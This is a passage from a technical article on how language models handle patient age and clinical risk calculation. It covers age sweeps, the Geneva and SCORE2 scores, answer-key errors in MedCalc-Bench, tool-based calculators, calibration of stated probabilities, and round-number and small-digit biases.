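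The two kinds of fault should affect a sweep differently. Copied noise or a misread numeral produces a dip or spike at a single age with no medical or social significance, such as 74. A stereotype makes the curve too steep or too flat over a whole range of ages, or adds a step at an age that society treats as a boundary, such as 18, 65 or 80.

Rewording the age can help show why the predicted risk changes. If the risk dips at "74" but not at "seventy-four", the numeral's token is the likely cause. If the model predicts the same risk for "a man in his seventies" and "a retired man" as it does for the numeral, the prediction comes from what it associates with older people in general.

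### How to run an age sweep

A sweep needs a few hundred real notes, because a single note may be unusual. The tester has to change every mention of the patient's age, including abbreviations such as "74 y/o" and any date of birth, and leave relatives' ages unchanged. For most notes, a range of about ten years either side of the true age avoids creating impossible patients. A hospital that plans to use the model should also test ages of 90 and over, written as numerals. If it treats teenagers, it should also test the step from 17 to 18, because Llama 3.3 70B had a break there in its hidden states.

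The tester records the predicted probability at each age, because a yes-or-no answer would miss most changes. For example, a model whose prediction falls from 95% to 85% still answers "yes".

Models that choose their words partly at random can give different answers to the same note, so *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a noise floor beside each effect. For Ministral 3 14B, explicit changes to the patient's description shifted the severity rating by 0.504 when the random settings differed between runs, about the same as the noise floor of 0.505. When the settings were the same, the shift was 0.101. Using the same random settings for every run, or reading the probability directly as Zhan and colleagues did, makes small effects of age easier to see.

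Even without randomness, a harmless change of wording can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported strong effects of gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after they accounted for the effect of rewording.

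The control for an age sweep keeps the age and rewords the phrase around it, for example from "74-year-old man" to "man aged 74". The rewording should alter about as many tokens as the age edit does, because larger edits tend to change the predicted risk more. The tester can then compare the effects of the two edits on each note. Yang and colleagues found that such paired comparisons of probabilities detect effects far better than counts of changed answers.

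The tester should also check the curve for each note, because an average can hide dips that occur at different ages in different notes. *Talking Trees* (2025), a study of decision trees, checks one curve per case and gives an index of +1 if every curve moves in the required direction and 0 if half of them do. In an age sweep of 70 yearly steps, almost any curve will contain a tiny drop, so the tester should count only drops larger than the effect of rewording.

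A drop of that size at the same age in most notes should cause concern, unless the outcome actually becomes less likely at that age. With a fine-tuned classifier, the tester can compare the dips with the outcome rates at each age in the training data, and a match suggests that the model copied noise from that data. A flat curve is also a warning if age is known to matter for the outcome, as is a curve much steeper than the effect of age in a conventional formula that accounts for the patient's illnesses.

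For a system with a fixed alert threshold, the most direct measure is how many times each patient's estimate crosses the threshold as age increases. If risk rises steadily with age, the estimate can cross a 10% threshold only once. The copied risks in the earlier table cross it three times between 72 and 75. A patient whose estimate crosses more than once would, at some age, lose an alert by getting a year older.

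## Clinical risk scores calculated by a language model

Points-based clinical risk scores are meant to jump at certain ages, although a jump in an age sweep usually indicates an error. A language model that calculates such a score has to place each jump at the right age and use several other facts correctly. The scoring rules are public, so anyone can check the result.

### Five steps to a risk category

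The revised Geneva score estimates how likely it is that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, list its points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or in the lungs | 3 |
| Surgery or a leg fracture within one month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
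| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing the deep leg veins, with swelling of one leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high.

An invented patient is 65, once had a clot in the leg, had an operation two weeks ago and has a heart rate of 104. The model has to recall the table, extract these four facts from the note and compare the age and heart rate with their cutoffs. It then adds the points (3 + 2 + 5 = 10) and assigns the category, intermediate. On the patient's 66th birthday, the total becomes 11 and the category becomes high.

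A mistake at any of the five steps can undo that change. The table shows one invented error per step for the patient at 66:

| Step | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the rule | 3 points instead of 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more | 9, intermediate |
| Extract the facts | An earlier heart rate of 90 instead of 104 | 9, intermediate |
| Apply the cutoffs | 66 treated as not over 65 | 10, intermediate |
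| Add up | The points for surgery left out | 9, intermediate |
| Assign the category | 11 placed in the intermediate band | 11, intermediate |

All five errors produce the same wrong category, so a tester who sees only the final category can't tell which step failed. A tester may also miss an age error, because the point for age changes the category in only 22 of the 192 possible combinations of the other findings.

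### Claude Opus 4.8 and the Geneva score

Heston and Hwang tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could recall the rule separately from whether it could use it. They listed the score's components without naming the score and asked for a weight for each. The model returned the published points exactly in all ten attempts, and in ten more with the list reworded and reordered.

They then described all 384 possible patients to the model and asked for a one-word answer of low, intermediate or high. One wording stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added that anything unlisted was absent. They ran each wording twice, for 1,536 answers in total.

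| Result | Present and absent findings | Present findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Category matched the Geneva score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients rated low | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Stated totals that matched the score | 52.8% (104 of 197) | 91.8% (89 of 97) |
| Same category in both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |

Both wordings contain the same information. Heston and Hwang think the list of absent findings probably caused most of the difference. In every run, when patients had equal Geneva scores, the model gave the patient with more absent findings the lower risk category more often than the higher one. A points table ignores absent findings, but if a model estimates risk from the description as a whole, each "absent" may lower its estimate. The two wordings also differ in length, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the absent findings.

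Claude was asked for a single word but often wrote out a calculation. The figures for totals cover only 294 of the 1,536 answers, because Heston and Hwang could check only answers that named a Geneva score, did not name the alternative Wells rule and stated a total. Most of the other answers were direct and showed no calculation.

The model was not told to use the Geneva score, so a category that differed from the Geneva category was not necessarily a mistake. The model might have used its own judgement or another rule. This doesn't explain most of the wrong totals in answers that named a Geneva score, although 16 of the 93 mismatches under the first wording fitted a simplified version of the score.

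It also does not cover the cases in which the model gave inconsistent results. Heston and Hwang compared 12,738 pairs in which one patient had every finding of the other and at least one more. In 2.3% to 3.3% of the pairs, depending on the run, the model put the patient with more findings in the lower category, which is impossible under any rule that only adds points. Random variation may explain many of these cases, since about a quarter of the patients changed category between two identical runs.

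The study used only two ages, 48 and 72, so it does not show whether Claude would add the point at the right birthday.

### SCORE2 and the missing formula

Some risk scores use an equation that a doctor would not work out by hand. SCORE2, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, from age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol.

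Age affects the result again when the estimate is assigned to a risk category. Under the European Society of Cardiology's 2021 guideline, high risk starts at 2.5% for people under 50 and at 5% from 50 to 69, so a risk of 4% is high at 49 and low-to-moderate at 50. A person's category can therefore fall on their 50th birthday, even though the equation slightly raises the estimate.

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, tested eleven models on 30 invented outpatient notes, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and choose one of three risk categories. Ten notes described patients with conditions such as diabetes, for whom the ESC guideline sets the category without SCORE2.

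The models extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and invented facts and has a maximum of 1. Their risk estimates were much worse. The average error ranged from 1.22 to 3.16 percentage points, which is large when the high-risk band is only five points wide.

To measure agreement with a committee of three cardiologists, the researchers used a weighted kappa. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and a miss by two categories counts four times as much as a miss by one. They then put each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the published SCORE2 equation and compared the results. The table covers the 20 notes to which SCORE2 applied, for six of the models:

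| Model | Average error, percentage points | Kappa, model's own category | Kappa, category recalculated from its extracted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.27 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.90 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 1.92 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.23 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Recalculation raised the kappa of all eleven models to between 0.85 and 0.90. The weakest models gained the most because they had read the notes about as well as the strongest.

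Ferreira Santos and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to calculation. But their prompt deliberately left out the equation and the age-specific thresholds, so each model had to recall about a dozen coefficients before it could calculate anything. Because the spreadsheet supplied both the formula and the arithmetic, the experiment can't show which of the two the models lacked.

Some models also chose a category that contradicted their own estimate, as Claude Opus 5 did with the overloaded beams. GPT-4o did this in 10 of 40 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counted as doing so in 25 of 40, but it gave a numerical estimate in only 18 cases, so most of those 25 are probably cases where it gave no estimate.

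Eight doctors classified the same Portuguese notes and had a pooled kappa of 0.52 over all 30 notes. Eight of the eleven models matched or beat this. Individual doctors' kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. No doctor was off by two categories on any note, but six of the models sometimes were. The sample is small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### MedCalc-Bench and its answer key

The best-known test of this skill is MedCalc-Bench, which Khandekar and colleagues published in 2024. Each question contains a patient note and a request for a particular score or value. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, the current test set has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. An answer must match the official one exactly if the calculator adds points, but may differ by up to 5% if it applies an equation.

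Language models helped produce the reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and ordinary programs calculated the scores. If GPT-4 misread a note, its error carried over into the reference answer.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the answers to the original 1,047 test questions by running Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each, with web search and code. It accepted an answer only if at least four runs agreed, or three agreed and another came close. At least 27% of the official answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. For example, one question asked for a sodium value corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

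Doctors then worked out the answers to 50 disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the original key on 10 and with the new one on 37. These were the cases where the two keys differed most, so the original key is far better overall than 10 out of 50 suggests. The new key can also be wrong, because it comes from five runs of one model, which can all make the same mistake.

Ye and colleagues also tested four leading models from February 2026. They scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answer key and 16 to 23 points higher against the new one. The errors can also spread through training. A copy of Qwen3 8B rewarded for matching the original answers later agreed with the doctors 38.4% of the time, compared with 51.9% for a copy rewarded for matching the new ones.

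*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, March 2026) compared all 55 of the benchmark's calculator programs with their medical sources and found more than 20 errors. A misspelling, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient's Charlson index, a score based on other illnesses. The program for CURB-65, a pneumonia score, gave a point for blood urea nitrogen above 19 mg/dL instead of above 20, so a model that applied the published cutoff to a value of 20 would have been marked wrong.

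Some disagreements over a calculated score come from differing conventions and have no single right answer. In *Unknown is not normal*, a program for the Cockcroft–Gault equation matched only 51% of the answers in the corrected benchmark, even when it used the benchmark's own extracted values. In the benchmark, body-mass index determines whether the patient's actual, ideal or adjusted weight goes into the equation, and the program followed a different convention.

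### What a MedCalc-Bench score measures

Scores on the benchmark depend heavily on the help the model gets. The figures below all use the corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified. Most come from *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The GLM figures come from Krohn-Grimberghe's audit, which corrected some of the reference answers.

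| Model | Help | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None, direct prompting | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Instruction to write out steps | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | One solved example | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training cases | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning to extract values, with separate programs to calculate | 86.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | No formula | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | The calculator's formula and rules in the prompt | 81.5% |
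| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 86.2% |

The same base model can produce scores of 14% and 87%. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark mainly tests exact arithmetic and memory for formulas, which doctors look up, since supplying the formula added almost 30 points. By the audit's estimate, reading the note accounts for only three to five points of the difficulty.

That division is approximate because GLM-4.6V had access to Python and may have used it in the test without a formula, which would have raised the starting score. Krohn-Grimberghe also estimates that a strong model could reach 95% to 97%. This estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would solve every question the weaker GLM-4.6V solved. GPT-5.2 also helped judge which of its own remaining errors were faults in the benchmark.

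The 5% tolerance makes the benchmark a poor test of how precisely a model handles age. For a patient aged 74, Cockcroft–Gault multiplies by 140 − 74 = 66. A model that used 71 or 77 would multiply by 69 or 63, so its answer would be off by 4.5% and still be marked correct. The 2021 version of CKD-EPI, another kidney formula, multiplies by 0.9938 for each year of age, so an answer based on an age eight years too high would still be within 5%.

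Krohn-Grimberghe gives an example in which GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This has the same effect as entering a 53-year-old patient's age as 51.8. The model loses a mark for this error only if other errors push the result further off.

Answers for points-based scores must match exactly, but an error in age changes the score only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of a cutoff. With 20 questions per calculator, few patients will be within a year of a cutoff. A good result therefore shows that a model can usually produce a named score from a published case report, but it is little evidence that the model scores patients correctly near the age cutoffs.

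The benchmark also tells the model which calculator to use, whereas doctors choose one themselves. *MedCalc-Pro* has 2,268 cases, some of which don't name the calculator, need several calculators or use the result of one as input to another. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) widened the range to 709 Chinese-language tasks. The best model without extra training, Qwen3 235B, got 31.1% right. The model trained in the paper did better but still made errors with unit conversions and rules that combine several conditions.

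### Code for the calculation

The natural remedy is to let a language model read the note and an ordinary program calculate the score. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* reports that accuracy rose from 33% to over 95% once models had access to medical calculators.

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the programs. It was given each calculator's rules from the web, wrote the code, tested it on eight training cases and fixed it in up to four rounds. The fine-tuned Qwen3 8B then filled in a form with the values from each note, and the program calculated the answer. The same model scored 86.7% with the programs and 69.5% without them.

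Code written by a model can be wrong. Even with perfect inputs, the programs gave the wrong answer in about 5% of cases. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer word contains the shorter one, the program converted a dose of hydrocortisone as if it were cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

Eight random cases are also a weak test of an age cutoff. A program that gave a point for "65 or over" instead of "over 65" would pass unless one of the eight patients was exactly 65. Hospitals can avoid much of this risk by using a calculator that people have already checked and by testing it at each cutoff.

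### Results on real hospital documents

Most of these tests use invented notes or published case reports. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) instead used discharge letters and other reports from a German heart centre, covering 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on calculating three scores: CHA₂DS₂-VASc for stroke, HAS-BLED for bleeding and EuroSCORE II for death after heart surgery.

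The researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, a model read the documents and calculated the score alone. In the second, the model extracted the values using passages that a search program found in the medical literature, and code did the sums. In the third, which they call the pipeline, code also did the sums, but cardiologists had written detailed instructions for extracting each item.

Experts worked out the correct scores from the same documents. The table also includes the scores that the treating doctors had recorded. Krippendorff's α measures agreement on the risk category, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

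| Source of the score | Average α | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Literature search, then code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Expert instructions, then code (pipeline) | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The typical errors average points from two scores with percentage points from the third, so they are useful only for comparing the rows.

The models had little trouble adding points. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, each model's stated total matched the sum of its own components in more than 97% of cases. EuroSCORE II was much harder because it puts a weighted sum through the logistic function, as a classifier does. For five of the six models, the stated result matched the one calculated from the model's own components in at most 15.8% of cases.

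*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 models on another points-based score, using the diagnosis lists of 200 German patients. It also found that calculation errors were rare, but accuracy ranged from only 34% to 79%, mostly because the models lacked or misapplied medical knowledge.

In the study by Roeschl and colleagues, the models made a similar mistake with HAS-BLED. The score adds a point for a systolic blood pressure above 160, but the models often gave the point for a diagnosis of hypertension without comparing the patient's pressure with the cutoff, even if treatment had brought it down.

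The literature set-up and the pipeline both used code, so the large gap between them must come mostly from extraction. The average accuracy for each component of CHA₂DS₂-VASc rose from 91.7% for the models alone to 97.4% for the pipeline. If errors were independent, all seven components would be right for about 55% of patients with the models alone and 83% with the pipeline.

The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence for the pipeline than it appears, because the doctors had recorded their scores during routine work and may have copied old ones, while the experts had a form with every definition. The experts' definitions also resemble the instructions that cardiologists wrote for the pipeline, which could favour the pipeline. Even so, the pipeline found 11 patients whose correct stroke score indicated a need for anticoagulant drugs, although their doctors had judged otherwise.

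### When the extracted facts are wrong

A program applies its formula to whatever values it receives, including wrong ones. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Garin, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports an input error of this kind in the files of 231 Swiss patients. The software that converted the scanned forms to text sometimes turned a checkbox into "x Yes x No", which left the answer unclear. All 12 models tested read this as yes, even though the prompt told them to report missing data.

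As a result, the models recorded high blood pressure in 90.0% of the patients, compared with 73.6% in a manual check, and abnormal blood fats in 80.1%, compared with 47.6%. Their overall accuracy across 38 items was 94.7%, which does not reveal this problem. EuroSCORE II uses neither item, but wrongly recording high blood pressure in a patient with atrial fibrillation would add a point to the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score.

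In the study by Garin and colleagues, using code did not improve the EuroSCORE II values. On average, the program's results were 1.88 percentage points below those of the hospital's heart specialists, and a language model's were 1.42 points below. The best local model was off by 5.38 points on average, more than the average score of 4.35%, which doesn't support the study's conclusion that language models calculate the score accurately. The mean difference is small because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

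A program that applies the official formula can't be worse than a language model at calculating the result. The program must therefore have received different inputs from the ones the specialists used, or the specialists' values were inexact. The study shows that calculating with code doesn't resolve a disagreement about the facts.

Facts missing from a note need separate treatment. MedCalc-Bench counts a finding that the note does not mention as absent or normal. *Unknown is not normal* tested this convention on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six calculators, with Claude Haiku 4.5 extracting the facts. The convention put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. In 584 real case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in only 52%. For HEART, a chest pain score, they were enough in only 13% of the reports for that score.

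The proposed solution is a program that keeps "unknown" as a third value and calculates the lowest and highest possible totals. Suppose the Geneva patient's heart rate is missing. At 65, the clot and the operation give 5 points, and the heart rate can add 0, 3 or 5. The total is between 5 and 10, so the category is intermediate whatever the heart rate is. At 66, the range is 6 to 11, and the program has to prompt for the heart rate because it could make the risk high.

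In the synthetic cases, this method was right 99.4% of the time when a simulated doctor answered every question correctly, unless a test result was not yet available. It asked about half as many questions as a program that requested every missing fact. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, at 99.6%. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5% and the program's to 87.0%. In 2.7% of those cases the agent chose a category before the facts determined it, which the program never did.

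## Probabilities that a model states directly

Published scores exist for only some outcomes, but a doctor can ask a language model for the probability of any other. Software can get this probability from the likelihood the model assigns to its answer words, as Zhan and colleagues did with NEGATIVE and POSITIVE, or by asking the model to write a figure such as "10%". The two methods often give different probabilities for the same patient.

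### Answer likelihoods and stated figures

Suppose the 74-year-old in the first note has a 10% risk of dying. The best one-word answer to "Will he die?" is "No", and a model trained to give the best answer may put 99% of its probability on that word, so the answer likelihood implies a risk of 1%. If the prompt asks for a percentage, the same model may write "10%", because text about such patients contains figures of that size. The stated figure therefore depends on which figures the model tends to write.

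*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared the two methods on a question that nobody can answer with certainty. Each model received ten facts about a person from US Census data, such as age and sex, and had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To get the likelihood, the researchers offered answers A and B in both orders and averaged the scores. To get the stated figure, they began the model's reply with "0." and took the most likely digits. They tested 17 language models on 160,000 people, along with two conventional models trained on data from 1.5 million others.

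To measure calibration, they sorted the scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the observed rate:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in band b − average score in band b|

Here n_b is the number of people in band b and n is the total. If 80 of 100 patients have an average score of 5% but 10% of them die, and the other 20 have an average score of 30% and 30% of them die, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04.

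| Model | Calibration error, likelihood | Calibration error, stated figure | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-trained | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
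| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression, but their likelihoods were badly calibrated. The scores of base models clustered around 0.5, while those of instruction-trained models were often close to 0 or 1. The base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUROC, so instruction training made the scores more extreme without adding information about income.

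Asking for a stated probability reduced the calibration error of most instruction-trained models but slightly worsened their ranking of cases by risk. GPT-4o mini was well calibrated on this task, but a different model did best on each of the other tasks. A user therefore needs some local data to know which model to trust. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Reasoning before the answer

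Reasoning mode helps a model with arithmetic but can make the probability it assigns to its answer uninformative. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked two open-weight models whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III would die in hospital. When the models answered without reasoning first, the probability of their preferred answer varied between 0.5 and 1. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, that probability was at least 0.9998 for every patient.

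The cause is probably the text the model has just written. In 71.7% of cases, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die". The next word is then almost certain, so that word's likelihood repeats the verdict and no longer reflects any doubt. The reasoning also tended to list evidence for only one outcome. When the researchers measured risk as the share of ten answers that predicted death, telling the model to weigh the evidence for both survival and death lowered the calibration error from 0.236 to 0.205.

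Counting answers in this way ranked patients better than a single stated figure only when the model answered about 30 times per patient. A stated figure takes only one answer, but it is coarse. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-120b stated only 55 different values across all the patients, compared with 1,375 for its likelihoods, and one value made up 37% of its stated answers. This version of the MIMIC-III data includes height but not age, so the results show how models express risk, not how they use age.

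### Comparison with conventional models

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models, 5 BERT-style models and 11 conventional models on hospital data. On notes from the first 24 hours after admission, the best zero-shot model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.908. GatorTron, a clinical language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.880.

They describe this advantage as decisive, but the test set had only 200 patients, of whom 20 died, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is about 0.05, larger than the gap. Zhan and colleagues tested on 5,666 records with 912 deaths and found no significant difference between zero-shot Qwen3 8B and logistic regression on word frequencies, which was trained on only 264 to 1,733 local records per cancer type. The two approaches therefore look roughly equal on notes.

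The results on structured records, which consist mostly of laboratory values and vital signs, look quite different. The table shows the AUROC on MIMIC-IV:

| Model and input | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, discharge summary | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, structured record | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5, both together | 0.920 | 0.738 |
| Best conventional model, structured record | 0.943 | 0.825 |

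GPT-5 did much worse than the conventional models when it received mostly numbers, and adding those numbers to the discharge summary lowered its score.

Weak number handling is only one possible reason for the gap. Doctors write discharge summaries after the outcome, so a summary can reveal a death even after the researchers delete words such as "expired". The conventional models had also learned from thousands of patients, which explains part of the gap. When AdaCare, the best of them at predicting death, was trained on only ten patients, its AUROC fell to 0.800, below the 0.860 of GPT-4o with example cases in its prompt.

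When preparing the notes, Zhu and colleagues replaced every character that was not a letter or a digit with a space. A temperature of 38.4 would become "38 4", and a blood pressure of 118/70 would become "118 70". Models that rank patients well on such notes therefore probably rely mainly on the words rather than on exact numbers.

### Survival estimates from identical facts

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* makes a fairer comparison, because both kinds of model received the same facts. The study covered five types of cancer in about 25,000 patients from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and about 91,000 patients of the Providence hospital network. GPT-5.6-Sol read the facts as a short text and wrote the probability of survival at 21 points over ten years. The study compared it with random survival forests, which are sets of decision trees fitted to survival times. A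 separate forest was trained for each cancer in each patient group.

GPT-5.6-Sol estimated survival times fairly well. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer, its error was smaller than the forest's, at 5.52 years compared with 6.58, but only 35% of those patients had died, and the researchers had to estimate the survival times of the rest.

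GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients by risk less accurately than the forest, with a lower c-index for every cancer in both groups. The c-index, which is similar to the AUROC, is the probability that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. GPT-5.6-Sol also failed, in all ten cases, a test of whether actual survival times fit the predicted curves, and it tended to underestimate long-term survival. The forest passed this test for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but only for pancreatic cancer in Providence. The test detects smaller errors in larger groups, which may explain some of the forest's failures among the thousands of Providence patients. Group size can't explain all of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, because it also failed with 622 pancreatic patients.

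The researchers then gave both models only some of the facts about patients with lung cancer. The table shows the c-index for four of the seven versions:

| Facts provided | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6-Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, Providence | GPT-5.6-Sol, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stage and progression of the disease | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Age, sex, smoking and ethnicity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
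| Tumour pathology | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In Providence, the gap was widest for the only set of facts that included age, so GPT-5.6-Sol may have used age less effectively than the forest did. However, many Providence records lacked some facts. The forest received a zero for each missing fact and could learn from which facts were missing, while the text for GPT-5.6-Sol left them out. In MSK-CHORD, the set that included age hardly helped either model. The researchers didn't test laboratory values alone, although that group contains the most numbers.

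The two studies suggest that language models lag furthest behind when the input is mostly numbers. Neither separates the effect of misusing numbers from the effect of not being trained on local data.

### Round figures and small digits

Models also write some probabilities more often than others. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models mostly state their confidence in their answers as a multiple of 5 between 80% and 100%.

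In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found the same in newer models. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. A scale from 0 to 20 made the ratings somewhat more informative. The models still preferred round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. These ratings measure a model's confidence in its own answers, but the 55 values of gpt-oss-120b show that stated patient risks cluster too.

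Round numbers in the prompt can also affect a model's answers. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to choose between two stocks, one of which lost money a given percentage of the time. As that percentage rose from 0 to 100, the probability of choosing that stock peaked at multiples of 10. They also had a model grade 1,000 essays, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. If ages in a prompt had the same effect, predicted risk would peak at 70 and 80. This would not explain why the older classifiers gave a higher risk at 73 than at 74.

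A different bias favours small digits. In many collections of real figures, the probability that a number begins with the digit d follows Benford's law:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the 22.4 terabytes of text used to train the OLMo 2 models. They also wrote arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and there were too few 8s and 9s. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

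The researchers traced the preference mainly to a small group of neurons in the last layers. Switching off some of these neurons corrected some of the errors, which is evidence that the neurons cause the bias. All six models tested were open-weight and from 2025 or earlier.

This bias could make a stated risk too high or too low. For example, a model that is uncertain about the first digit might write 12% or 2% instead of 8%.

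### A risk of 7.4% and a threshold of 7.5%

Suppose doctors offer a preventive drug to anyone with a risk of at least 7.5%. On the invented risk curve from earlier, the risk is 7.4% at age 70 and 7.9% at 71. A model that writes only multiples of 5 has to state 5% or 10%:

| Age | True risk | Correct decision | Decision if the model states 5% | Decision if the model states 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
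| 70 | 7.4% | no drug | no drug | drug |
| 71 | 7.9% | drug | no drug | drug |

At 70, either figure is wrong by about a third, but only 10% changes the decision. At 71, only 5% does.

A model that always rounded to the nearest multiple of 5 would make the correct decision at both ages, because the 7.5% threshold happens to lie halfway between 5 and 10. With the 10% alert from the earlier example, the same rounding would set off the alert at age 71 instead of 74. There is also no reason to expect a model to round consistently, since its round figures seem to come from a preference for certain tokens, not from rounding a precise estimate.

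Rounding also distorts an age sweep. If a model rounded the true risk to the nearest multiple of 5, it would state 10% at every age from 71 to 76 and 15% at 77, even though the true risk rises by less than one percentage point between 76 and 77.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps only if its answers vary. If it stated 10% in 48% of its replies and 5% in the rest, the average would be 7.4%. But it would take about 600 replies to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points, the distance between 7.4% and the threshold.

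*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a remedy that takes less computation. It averages the possible digits in each position, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "20%", with probabilities of 0.6 for 2 and 0.4 for 1 as the tens digit, and 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 5 as the units digit. The estimate is then 10 × (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) + 5 × 0.4, or 18%. This works directly for models such as Qwen3, which give each digit its own token. The averaging makes the scores finer but does not calibrate them.

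### Irrelevant details

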